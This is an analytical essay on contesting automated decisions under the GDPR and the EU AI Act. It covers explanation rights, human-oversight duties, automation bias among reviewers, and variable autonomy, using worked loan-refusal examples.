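Even a fair reviewer needs a reason to change a decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that the usual explanations of machine learning models do not provide one. They distinguish contesting a refusal, which means claiming it was a mistake, from recourse, in which a person accepts the refusal and learns how to qualify next time.

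Freiesleben and colleagues define a mistake by the bank's own standards. Suppose the bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so it approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%. A refusal is "normatively contestable" if the applicant would have repaid. It is "epistemically contestable" if her true data put her chance above 50% but the bank refused her because its model or its data were wrong. A refusal can be normatively contestable without being epistemically contestable, because every prediction carries some risk of error.

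An explanation can reveal odd behaviour without proving either kind of mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a German credit dataset and found a rejected applicant whom the model would have accepted for a loan of 1,382 instead of 1,344. Asking for more money should not make anyone a better risk, so the model is wrong somewhere. But it may have been right to reject this applicant and wrong only about the larger loan.

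In a simplified version of a counterexample from Freiesleben and colleagues, an applicant with a 20% chance of repaying is refused a loan, while a similar person with a 26% chance gets one because the model overestimates that chance. The applicant can fairly complain of inconsistency, but by the bank's standard both should have been refused. The researchers also prove comparable limits for two other methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME estimates how each factor influences results near the applicant's own, and Anchors looks for conditions that are enough to determine the result.

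The model in the loan example was poor. It classified 68% of test cases correctly, but 70% of the people in the dataset were good risks, so approving everyone would have been right more often. A better model would probably produce fewer such oddities, but the proofs do not depend on this model and apply to good models too.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. They derive a requirement from each and argue that the GDPR already supports all three.

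| Evidence | What the bank should do | Support in the GDPR, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good models disagree about the applicant | Tell her how much they disagree | The right to an explanation, and Recital 71 on reducing errors |
| The bank used wrong data | Show her the data and let her test the model with other values | The right to an explanation, and Recital 71 on correcting inaccuracies |
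| The model ignored a relevant fact | Let her submit further evidence | The right to express a point of view |

Models disagree because training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used at the start. Suppose the bank trains 100 models in the same way, all about equally accurate, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve her. Whatever the right answer is, at least 40 models are wrong about her. Her refusal then depended partly on which model the bank happened to pick.

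This is a good reason to look at her case again, but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal. The 40% is the share of models the bank might have used that approved her, not the probability that her refusal was wrong, because the 60 models that refused her may be right. The bank would also have to choose how much disagreement is enough.

The case for considering omitted facts is stronger. A student flagged for cheating by software can produce earlier drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the models make the best possible use of it. In practice, a bank has no model for a tenancy dispute or a new job offer, so the applicant has to negotiate with an employee and persuade them that the new fact matters.

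The GDPR expressly lets people see and correct their data and state their view. A duty to report disagreement between models is harder to justify, because the CJEU in the Dun & Bradstreet case required an explanation of the procedure actually applied, and the bank never applied the other 99 models to her application.

This evidence might not help with the €15 bill either. If people who forget small bills do default more often, the refusal may be correct by the bank's own standard, even if it seems harsh. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside ethical objections, including those to models that predict accurately but discriminate.

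### Costs, tactics and the burden of proof

Freiesleben and colleagues concede that their requirements could be expensive. A bank would have to train several models that all meet its legal obligations, answer everyone who sends new evidence, and risk exposing proprietary information. But they argue that the right to contest becomes meaningless without such support, and that an organisation that cannot provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

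This reply is convincing for loans, where staff time is probably the largest cost. The bank can train the additional models once and use them for all applicants, and a test query costs almost nothing. Reading a tenancy dispute takes an employee much longer. The German parliamentary committee's estimate of 15 minutes per challenge allows little time for the negotiation that Freiesleben and colleagues describe.

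Some applicants will also try to exploit the procedure. With a few test queries, the applicant in the example could discover that an income of €40,000 would get her the loan, and a dishonest applicant might then claim to earn that much. The bank can limit the number of queries and ask for payslips. Selective evidence is harder to deal with. For example, an applicant may submit a new employment contract but leave out rent arrears. The proof that more evidence reduces errors does not cover evidence that one side has selected in its own favour. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want an accurate decision, and they leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict.

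Honest applicants face the opposite problem, since they may be right but unable to prove it. Under the proposal, a person who disputes the bank's data has to prove the true values. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* proposes instead that the system's operator should have to show that its decision was fair and lawful. That is the better default, because the bank has the model and the records. The applicant should still have to explain what she thinks is wrong, and sometimes only she will have the document that settles the dispute.

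The burden also depends on what she is asking for. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes evidence good enough to start a review from evidence good enough to overturn a decision, and defines contestability by the lower standard. By that standard, the applicant who would have been accepted for a larger loan has good grounds for a review, even though the oddity does not prove that the refusal was wrong. This answers much of the criticism of explanations, because they can give her a reason to ask for a review, in which the bank can examine the records she does not have. A low threshold also means more reviews, and a bank might respond by shortening each one.

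Court cases suggest that access to those records matters a great deal. Stewart (2026) analysed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions and found that people without access to the evidence almost never succeeded. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 understands the result but cannot check it or test alternatives. People who obtain the evidence must still meet the legal rules on liability. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of access, because judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. However, the pattern fits the experience of the Uber drivers.

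Even a working appeals procedure can leave a faulty system in place. Lyons and colleagues describe Australia's robo-debt scheme, which for four years compared welfare payments with tax returns and automatically demanded money from people who appeared to have been overpaid. The government had to prove each debt, but in its letters it pressed people to prove that they owed nothing. An administrative tribunal overturned some debts for reasons that applied to the whole system, but the government kept using it. The government conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refund payments only after a class action. Many people who received a demand had never contested it.

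## The AI Act's human oversight duty and how human overseers perform

In the robo-debt scheme, an Australian tribunal cancelled individual debts, but the system that produced them kept running. The AI Act requires that people supervise "high-risk" AI systems while they operate and have the means to stop them. This category covers stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness, recruiting and managing workers, and deciding who receives public benefits. It also covers AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

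The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys software to assess loan applications, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer, but a bank that writes its own software is both.

### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 is mainly a design rule for providers. They must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the system to enable its overseers to:

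- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems, which is known as automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output in a particular case;
- intervene or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

At a bank, monitoring would probably fall to the risk manager, and interpreting and overriding scores to the loan officer. A stop button is clearly useful on a machine that might injure someone. A bank can also switch off its software, but applications will keep arriving, so this helps little unless the bank has enough staff to assess them.

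Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, but it does not require the overseer to override anything. A system could therefore comply even if its overseer accepted every result.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each verify it separately. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match may do the most harm in those fields. The second person may add little, as with Uber's two reviewers, because two people who separately look at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake.

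According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. This resembles the regulators' test for human involvement under the GDPR, but Article 26 does not expressly require overseers to consider all the relevant data about a person. The deployer must ensure that the data it feeds into the system are relevant and sufficiently representative, but this duty concerns the system as a whole.

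The deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system for the time being and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks subject to EU rules on internal governance meet the general monitoring duty by complying with those rules.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. That is a short time for someone who wants to contest a decision. CK waited more than five years for the EU's highest court to rule on what the credit agency had to tell her. Germany's new scoring law requires agencies to keep the information behind a score for a year.

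The 2026 amendment to the Act also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies used to have to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) they only have to support its development. The Act still has a stricter requirement that people who oversee high-risk systems be competent.

### An explanation without a review

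Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a loan officer reads an AI system's score and then genuinely makes their own decision. As the Amsterdam appeal court interprets the law, the applicant then has no right to learn the logic behind the score. Article 86 of the AI Act creates a right that partly fills this gap. According to the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, this right entered the Act "relatively quietly".

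*Article 86*, as published on the European Commission's website, covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system in Annex III, including decisions by people who use the system as an aid. The affected person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Since the person's own view of the harm counts, a bank should not be able to refuse an explanation merely because it sees no harm. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* notes an exclusion for safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and electricity supply.

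Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation, concludes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. The applicant should therefore get an explanation under one law or the other. This helps someone who suspects that a human review was a formality. If the bank says an employee made the decision, it has to explain what the software contributed. If the explanation shows that the employee only confirmed the score, the applicant can argue that the decision was solely automated and contest it under Article 22. However, the bank writes the explanation and might not disclose this.

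Bought scores could again leave applicants without an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions taken by the deployer, the party using the AI system under its own authority. If a credit agency runs the system and sells only the scores, the agency can say that it took no decision, and the bank can say that it never used the system. The SCHUFA judgment solves this if the bank draws strongly on the score, because the agency must then give an explanation under the GDPR. If the bank gives the score only moderate weight, the applicant may not be able to get an explanation from either company.

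The applicant cannot use Article 86 to make the bank reconsider, and nothing else in the Act gives her a general right to contest the decision. Overseers can reverse a result, but she has no right to make them do so. Article 85 lets her complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, if she thinks someone has broken it. BEUC recommends that people first request an explanation and then complain if it suggests a breach. This could expose a bank that has no competent overseers, but it does not help an applicant whose bank followed the Act and refused her because of a former flatmate's debt.

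BEUC also argues that consumers should be able to request human intervention whenever an AI-based decision may affect them significantly. That would be a sensible addition, but Article 86 does not include it. The AI Act leaves the applicant's GDPR rights intact, apart from special rules on using data to correct bias and to test systems. The GDPR gives her no specific right to contest a refusal if an employee really made the decision, but she may have a claim under discrimination law.

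| | Article 22 GDPR | Articles 14 and 26 AI Act | Article 86 AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the right or duty | The data subject has the right and the controller owes the duty | The provider designs for oversight and the deployer assigns the overseers | The affected person has the right and the deployer owes the duty |
| When it operates | Before the decision as a prohibition, afterwards as a right to review | From the design stage and throughout use | After the decision |
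| What it covers | Solely automated decisions with serious effects, however simple the software | High-risk AI systems, even if a person makes the final decision | Decisions with serious effects that use most kinds of Annex III system |
| What the affected person can demand | Human intervention, a chance to state a view, and a review | No review, though Annex III deployers must disclose that they use the system | An explanation |

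The AI Act is also narrower than the GDPR because it defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output. A fixed formula that a bank's staff wrote by hand, like the one in the worked loan example, may not meet that definition, but Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to it.

### When the duties begin

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council postponed them in June 2026 because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the responsible authorities. The amending regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

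Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems in Annex III, which include loan and recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products.

Many systems will stay exempt for longer, because the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A system counts as already on the market if the provider had sold that type and model by then, so a bank could install a new copy of an old credit model in 2029 without triggering the oversight duties. Systems intended for public authorities, such as those used to decide benefit claims, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but an old system at a private bank has no deadline unless its design changes significantly.

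The starting date of Article 86, the right to an explanation, is less clear. The amendment postponed three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in another chapter. The unofficial online edition of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date (*Article 113*) and gives the same date for the right to an explanation (*Article 86*), so in principle a refused applicant can already use that right.

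A bank could object that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so no system is legally high-risk yet. The applicant can answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. She will find it harder to answer an objection based on the transitional rule for old systems, which limits the application of "this Regulation", not just of the postponed sections. Every system in use today will be an old system by December 2027, so if a court reads the rule literally, Article 86 binds hardly anyone before then. The recital that explains the rule is about selling and certifying systems, so a court might limit the rule to those matters. Until a court decides, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

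Deployers of Annex III systems must tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, a decision about them, but that duty applies only from December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Until then, even if the right to an explanation already applies, many people will not know to ask for one because they will not know that a system was involved.

### Why overseers defer to software

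Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. An overseer may follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, for example by confirming a refusal even though payslips in the file show that the software used the wrong income. An overseer may also miss a problem because the software did not flag it. The second kind is easy to overlook, since many organisations ask staff to check only the cases the software flags.

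Automation bias can affect even diligent, intelligent people. Users have good reason to trust software that has been right a hundred times. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) describes people under pressure who receive risk rankings and cannot question the reasons behind them. An employee in that position can only agree or guess. Disagreeing may also be riskier for the employee. If a loan officer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the officer's name is on the file, but the officer is unlikely to be blamed for agreeing with the software.

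Unusually for a law, the AI Act names automation bias, but it treats the bias mainly as a matter of awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act's focus on providers because it does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also doubt that authorities can easily enforce an awareness requirement. An inspector can check whether an employee attended a course, but not whether the employee keeps its lesson in mind while working.

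The deployer controls much of the context in which overseers work. A provider can display a warning next to every score, but the bank using the system decides how many files an employee must finish in an hour. The duty to give overseers "the necessary support" could cover workload, and authorities should read it that way, because a warning on the screen will not make an employee with three minutes for each file more careful.

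Reviewers can fail by deferring to software, but they may also distrust it without good reason or bring their own prejudices to a decision, according to research cited in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024). Levitina concludes that human oversight could make matters worse for the people affected unless someone continually assesses how well it works. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets a standard for the quality of the human decision itself.

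### What an override rate can show

One way to assess reviewers is to count how often they override the software. A reviewer who never does so deserves suspicion, but a rate close to zero does not by itself prove rubber-stamping, because the rate also depends on how often the software is wrong. If only two of 1,000 recommendations are mistaken, a perfect reviewer will override just 0.2% of them.

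Suppose that a bank's software recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 40 are wrong. Four invented reviewers each check all of them.

| Reviewer | Refusals overturned | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals overturned | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file carefully | 35 (3.5%) | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| Agrees with everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Overturns files at random | 35 (3.5%) | 1 | 34 | 73 |
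| Distrusts the software | 200 (20%) | 34 | 166 | 172 |

The careful reviewer and the random reviewer override decisions at the same rate, but the careful reviewer removes most of the errors while the random reviewer nearly doubles them. The distrustful reviewer overrides far more often than the others and corrects the most wrong refusals, but leaves the bank with more than four times as many wrong decisions as the reviewer who did nothing. An applicant might still prefer the distrustful reviewer, because most of the new mistakes are loans to people who should have been refused. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm wrong approvals and wrong refusals each do.

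The bank can fill in such a table only if it knows which recommendations were wrong, and it usually doesn't. It can get around this by planting test files with known errors among the real ones. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted errors, a low override rate on ordinary files probably means that the software is good, whereas catching only two suggests that the reviewer probably defers to it. The errors should vary, since someone who spots a wrong income may still miss an outdated debt. The bank must also keep the test files from affecting real applicants.

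Another method is to have a second employee decide some cases without seeing the software's recommendation. If the employees who see the recommendation agree with it far more often than those who do not, it is influencing them. They may be right to follow it, so the bank would still need to find out who was correct when the two groups disagreed.

Courts rarely have such data, so they look at indirect signs. A high rate of agreement with the system and the time spent on each file are reasonable places to start. A log of dismissed alerts would have helped Uber in the Amsterdam case, but random overrides would count as much as justified ones. Written reasons and evidence from outside the system would have been more persuasive.

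### Does a human reviewer excuse a bad system?

A more fundamental criticism is that requiring human oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable. Ben Green made this argument about government algorithms in 2022. If people cannot reliably correct a system, requiring them to try lets the organisation use it anyway and blame them when it fails. Levitina similarly warns of "compliance washing", in which a controller satisfies the letter of data protection law without protecting anyone.

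Article 22 makes this danger worse, because a bank that adds a reviewer may avoid the prohibition on solely automated decisions, the GDPR's duty to explain and the right to contest. A mediocre reviewer who barely meets the legal test leaves the applicant with a poor decision and fewer rights than she would have had if the software had decided alone.

Some systems also have faults that reviewers of individual cases cannot fix. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI, which allowed the government to combine the data, violated the right to private life. Officials could not have fixed this by checking each risk report more carefully. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the court did not decide whether the reports were automated decisions under the GDPR,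 because its review did not depend on that.

Lazcoz and de Hert accept that human intervention does not solve every problem, but they propose to keep it, less as an individual right and more as part of the controller's accountability. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires a controller to comply with data protection principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. Human involvement would be one of the measures it has to justify with evidence. They would have the controller use the data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR already requires for serious automated decisions, both before introducing human intervention and throughout the system's life.

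On this approach, the bank would have to set out what the employee reviewing each refusal can see, how much time they have and how many planted errors they find. Merely recording that a review takes place would not be enough. If the evidence showed that the employee contributes nothing, the refusals would legally count as solely automated, and the bank would need one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) or a better procedure. Levitina would go further and assess the reviewers' qualifications, performance and even moral character. Performance is the most useful of these because a bank can measure it, while tests of character could easily become intrusive and arbitrary.

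The proposal answers much of the criticism, because an organisation can no longer use a reviewer who fails the test as an excuse. It also puts the burden on the organisation that holds the records, as the Amsterdam appeal court did. But the controller writes its own impact assessment, and the GDPR does not require it to publish the assessment. A bank that wants to keep its system can choose easy test files. The proposal therefore needs a regulator to request and check the assessment, and Green's criticism remains strong where no regulator does so.

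Lazcoz and de Hert also underestimated the individual right when they called Article 22 an "unenforceable second-class right". They mention that Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because it lacked the safeguards that Article 22(3) requires. Since then, individual complainants have obtained the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments, and a complaint on behalf of drivers led to the Dutch fine against Uber. The right to contest also supports accountability, because a controller that must show that its reviews work needs to know where they have failed, and the people affected are often the first to find out.

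### What a challenge can reveal

An overseer sees mostly what the system recorded. Even a careful, well-trained overseer will probably confirm a refusal based on the former flatmate's unpaid bill, because only the applicant can supply the missing fact.

Some mistakes do not appear in the overseer's statistics. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it can count the borrowers who defaulted but not the rejected applicants who would have repaid. A model that wrongly rejects thousands of reliable applicants may therefore look very accurate in the bank's reports. The bank could detect these errors by lending to a random sample of rejected applicants, but that costs money. Successful challenges reveal some of them at much lower cost.

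The overseer can compare thousands of results. A bank that relied only on complaints would miss discrimination that people lacked the information to complain about.

Almost half of the deactivated workers in the Texas survey said that the company later cleared them, but such self-reports cannot establish how many deactivations are wrong. Appeal success rates are also skewed, because people with good evidence are more likely to appeal than people who know that the accusation is true.

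A low number of appeals is just as ambiguous. The German parliamentary committee's rough estimate implies that about 400,000 credit enquiries a year produce a result that is not positive, and that people challenge 20,000 of them. If half of those challenges succeeded, they would establish 10,000 mistakes, or 2.5% of the unfavourable results, and leave 380,000 results untested. Some of the people who did not challenge would have accepted a correct result. Others would not have known about the right, or would have needed the flat or the phone too urgently to wait for a reply.

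An overseer can learn more from why challenges succeed than from how many do. If 30 applicants prove that a debt on their file belonged to someone else, and the same supplier provided 25 of those records, the bank should check every refusal that used this supplier's data. The AI Act does not expressly require deployers to pass such findings from the complaints desk to the overseers. But a series of upheld complaints could give a bank "reason to consider" that its system endangers fundamental rights. From December 2027, Article 26 will require a bank that has such reason to suspend the system, if the Act covers it.

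## Who holds control, and when the right applies, in systems with variable autonomy

A bank that finds a fault in its lending software can keep using the software to approve loans and have clerks handle the refusals until developers fix the fault. In this kind of design, which roboticists call variable autonomy, control passes between system and human, wholly or in part, during operation. Variable autonomy makes Article 22 harder to apply. The article covers a decision only if no human took a meaningful part in it, so the right to contest can depend on whether the system or a human was in control at the time.

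Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) argue in *Let Me Take Over* that variable autonomy can keep AI systems under meaningful human control. The paper shares three authors with *Contestable Black Boxes* and repeats its warning that an explanation alone does not let people contest a decision effectively. The organisation also has to show that the decision was correct and permissible, which requires examining the circumstances of the decision as well as the software.

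Methnani and colleagues discuss the GDPR in only one sentence of the paper. They write that it protects the right to contest decisions, and that this right is "an important aspect of human control" and should "further motivate systems with variable autonomy". They do not address the conditions in Article 22, under which the right may no longer apply once a person takes part in the decision. This matters because they cite the right as a reason for bringing people into decisions.

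### How control changes hands

Designers of a system with variable autonomy must decide which aspects of its autonomy can change, who changes them, and how, why and when. Methnani and colleagues divide these aspects into permissions (what the system may do alone), obligations (which tasks it has) and capabilities (what information and which other systems it can use). For example, a bank could withdraw its loan software's permission to refuse any applicant, assign it only small loans, or cut off its access to a credit agency that had supplied wrong records.

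In a human-initiative system, only people can change the level of autonomy, as when a risk manager turns off automatic refusals. In a mixed-initiative system, the software can also start a transfer of control, for example by sending a clerk any file with inconsistent income figures. *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2025) adds systems in which only the machine makes the change, though somebody has usually decided beforehand what should trigger it.

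A change in autonomy can be a single step, such as switching off automatic refusals, or gradual, such as slowly raising the largest loan the software may grant alone. It can prevent an error or correct one. Designers can plan the change, or people can make it when something unexpected happens. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024) draws this last distinction for robots.

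A single transfer at the bank might go like this:

1. The software notices that an applicant's stated income is twice the figure on her payslip.
2. Under a rule that the bank wrote months ago, it loses permission to decide her case and sends the file to a clerk.
3. The clerk sees why the file has arrived, compares the documents and decides.
4. The software takes the next application.

The second step works only if a clerk is available, competent and authorised to decide. Methnani and colleagues warn that designers cannot assume a human will respond, so the system needs a fallback. If the fallback is for the software to refuse the application by default after three days, no human has decided the applicant's case, even though the bank referred it to one.

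### A robot with two drivers

Researchers have studied these transfers mostly with robots. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested a system in which both an automated controller and the remote operator could change a robot's level of autonomy during a task. They ran two experiments modelled on disaster response, one in simulation and one with a real robot. Systems that let the operator switch levels did better at navigation than systems with one fixed mode, such as steering by hand throughout. In the simulation, letting the controller switch as well improved navigation further and reduced the operator's workload.

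With the real robot, Chiou and colleagues found a problem they call a conflict for control between the operator and the controller. For instance, an operator might take over to steer around rubble, and the controller might then take control back because the robot was moving too slowly.

A person can also receive control without knowing the situation. An operator watching one robot may suddenly have to steer another away from a hole she has not seen. According to *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (2026), drivers of semi-automated cars have probably lost track of the road by the time the car asks them to take over, especially if they were on the phone or talking to a passenger. They do better with more time and more information about the hazard.

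Handing control to the machine can also cause trouble. In trials described in *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control*, an operator lined a robot up with a valve and the automation then took over to close it. Even planned switches like this could be a problem for operators.

A bank clerk has an easier task than the driver because she can safely spend ten minutes reading a file. But she may not know what the software has already checked, or that it was never given the tenancy agreement. The bank has little excuse for not telling her, since it has time to do so and a car's designers do not.

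### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments used the phrase before anyone had defined it precisely. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing. They adapted these from a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own.

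Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One way to test this is to ask what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It was reliable only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have taken a husky in snow for a wolf. The bank's scoring formula has a similar weakness. It is meant to respond to whether people pay their debts, but it detects an entry in a register, so it would mistake the applicant with her former flatmate's unpaid bill for someone who does not pay her debts.

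Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. At a bank, developers might know that the score works badly for self-employed people but assume that clerks will correct it, while the clerks assume that the score is sound.

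Transferring control can improve tracking by passing a case to someone who can respond to more reasons than the software can. A rule that sends every self-employed applicant to a clerk would do this, and would also keep the software away from cases it handles badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars if they cannot deal safely with cyclists. But a transfer achieves little if the clerk sees only the score, and it makes tracking worse if the bank hands difficult files back to the software when its clerks are busy.

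Variable autonomy helps tracing mainly because designers must define everyone's role before control can pass between them. Methnani and colleagues emphasize this, and they are right that a bank cannot program a referral without deciding who receives it. The drawback is that each handover gives people another chance to assume that someone else is responsible. *Still Not Solved* points out that when robots can act on their own initiative, operators may not even know whether a movement followed from their own command. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would require operators to check beforehand whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers to make that check possible. For example, a clerk should find out that her screen does not show payslips before she refuses anyone.

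Neither condition requires the system to respond to the reasons of the person it affects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count, provided they are human, and accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad aims. If a bank's software refuses exactly the applicants its managers want to refuse, and the managers understand this and accept responsibility, the bank may satisfy both conditions. The applicant would still have no say in the decision without a right to contest it.

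### Ten thousand loan applications

Suppose the bank keeps its invented scoring formula but replaces the single cut-off with two. The software approves anyone who scores at least 420, refuses anyone below 360 and sends everyone in between to a clerk. The bank relies on the exception for contracts and meets its conditions. In one month it receives 10,000 applications. The software approves 6,000, refuses 1,500 and refers 2,500. The clerks read the referred files properly, approve 1,500 and refuse 1,000.

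The 1,500 people whom the software refused can invoke Article 22(3).

The 6,000 approved applicants also received solely automated decisions. Palmiotto (2024) argues in *When Is a Decision Automated?* that Article 22 covers favourable decisions, because the EU's Law Enforcement Directive refers to "adverse" legal effects and the GDPR does not. On that view, an approved applicant has the same right to contest if the approval significantly affects her. Most would have no reason to use it, but someone who asked for €10,000 and got €5,000 might.

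The 1,000 people whom the clerks refused have no right under Article 22(3), because a human made the decision. One of them is the applicant who scored 370. Under the old single cut-off, the software refused her and she could contest the refusal. Now a clerk has seen the unpaid bill on her file and turned her down without asking whose it was. She can still have the entry corrected, but Article 22 does not oblige the bank to reconsider the loan. An applicant who scored 350, whom the bank considers a worse risk, can demand a review.

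The answer changes if the bank moves a threshold or the clerks work differently.

| Arrangement | Refused by software | Refused by clerks | Refused applicants who can invoke Article 22(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses below 360 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 of 2,500 |
| Software refuses below 380 | 2,200 | 500 | 2,200 of 2,700 |
| Software refuses nobody | 0 | 2,400 | 0 of 2,400 |
| Software refuses below 360, clerks rubber-stamp the rest | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 of 2,500 |

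Raising the lower threshold to 380 moves 700 people from the clerks to automatic refusal. All 700 gain the right to contest, including the applicant with 370 points, but 200 of them are refused a loan that the clerks would have approved. Giving more people the right to contest is therefore not always an improvement.

If the software refuses nobody, clerks decide all 4,000 doubtful cases and no refused applicant has the GDPR right to contest the decision. Some public authorities have chosen this design. Under the rules of ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who do not need a visa, the system automatically approves travellers when its checks find nothing, and officials decide the rest. Norway's immigration directorate has automated some residence and citizenship approvals in the same way, according to Palmiotto. Most people would probably rather have a human than a program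 refuse them, but anyone refused under this design can appeal only if another law allows it.

In the last row, the software recommends refusal for referred applicants who score below 390, and the clerks follow its recommendations in 2,475 of the 2,500 cases. This agreement rate does not prove that the reviews were mere formalities. But if a court found that they were in all 1,000 cases the clerks refused, those decisions would count as solely automated too, and every refused applicant could invoke Article 22(3). If a clerk had read one of those files carefully before agreeing with the software, only that applicant would lack this right.

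### Same system, different rights

Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identify this as one of five difficulties in applying Article 22 to decisions with several stages. They call it "selective automation on subsets of data subjects despite generally adequate human input". The bank could truthfully say that clerks play a large part in its lending, but clerks played no part in 1,500 of the refusals. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt notes in a review of the article for Jotwell that human input added for everyone can leave some people without its protection. Judging each refusal on its own protects the 1,500, but not the 1,000 people whom the clerks refused.

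With variable autonomy, whether Article 22(3) applies can change within a day. Suppose that whenever more than 200 files are waiting, the software decides the cases it would normally refer to a clerk, and refuses anyone who scores below 390. Two people each score 370 because of someone else's unpaid bill. A clerk refuses the woman who applies on Tuesday morning, and the software refuses the man who applies on Sunday evening, when more than 200 files are waiting. Only he can invoke Article 22(3), and neither of them knows about the queue.

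Ulgen argues in *User Rights and Adaptive A/IS* that people should know before they use an autonomous system whether it will be fully or partially in operation. This notice would help, but "partially" is too vague for someone who wants to contest a refusal. The two applicants need to know who decided their cases, and the bank can tell them only after the decision.

If the clerk rang the woman who applied on Tuesday before deciding, and heard about the flatmate, a defender of Article 22 could fairly say that she has already had the human judgment that the man must ask for. It would then be reasonable for the two applicants to have different rights. But a clerk can pass the regulators' test without speaking to her and still repeat the error, in which case nobody hears her before the decision or reviews it afterwards.

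The referral itself can also do harm. From 2015 to 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials examined the higher-risk applications more closely. When two organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. It agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case, as Palmiotto recounts.

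If software alone assigns someone to a queue, and the queue significantly affects their chances, there is a good argument that the assignment is itself an automated decision. Waiting two more days for a loan would rarely be serious enough to qualify. Binns and Veale list uncertainty about where "the decision" lies as another of their five difficulties, and they doubt that courts or regulators can find clear and consistent answers for many realistic systems.

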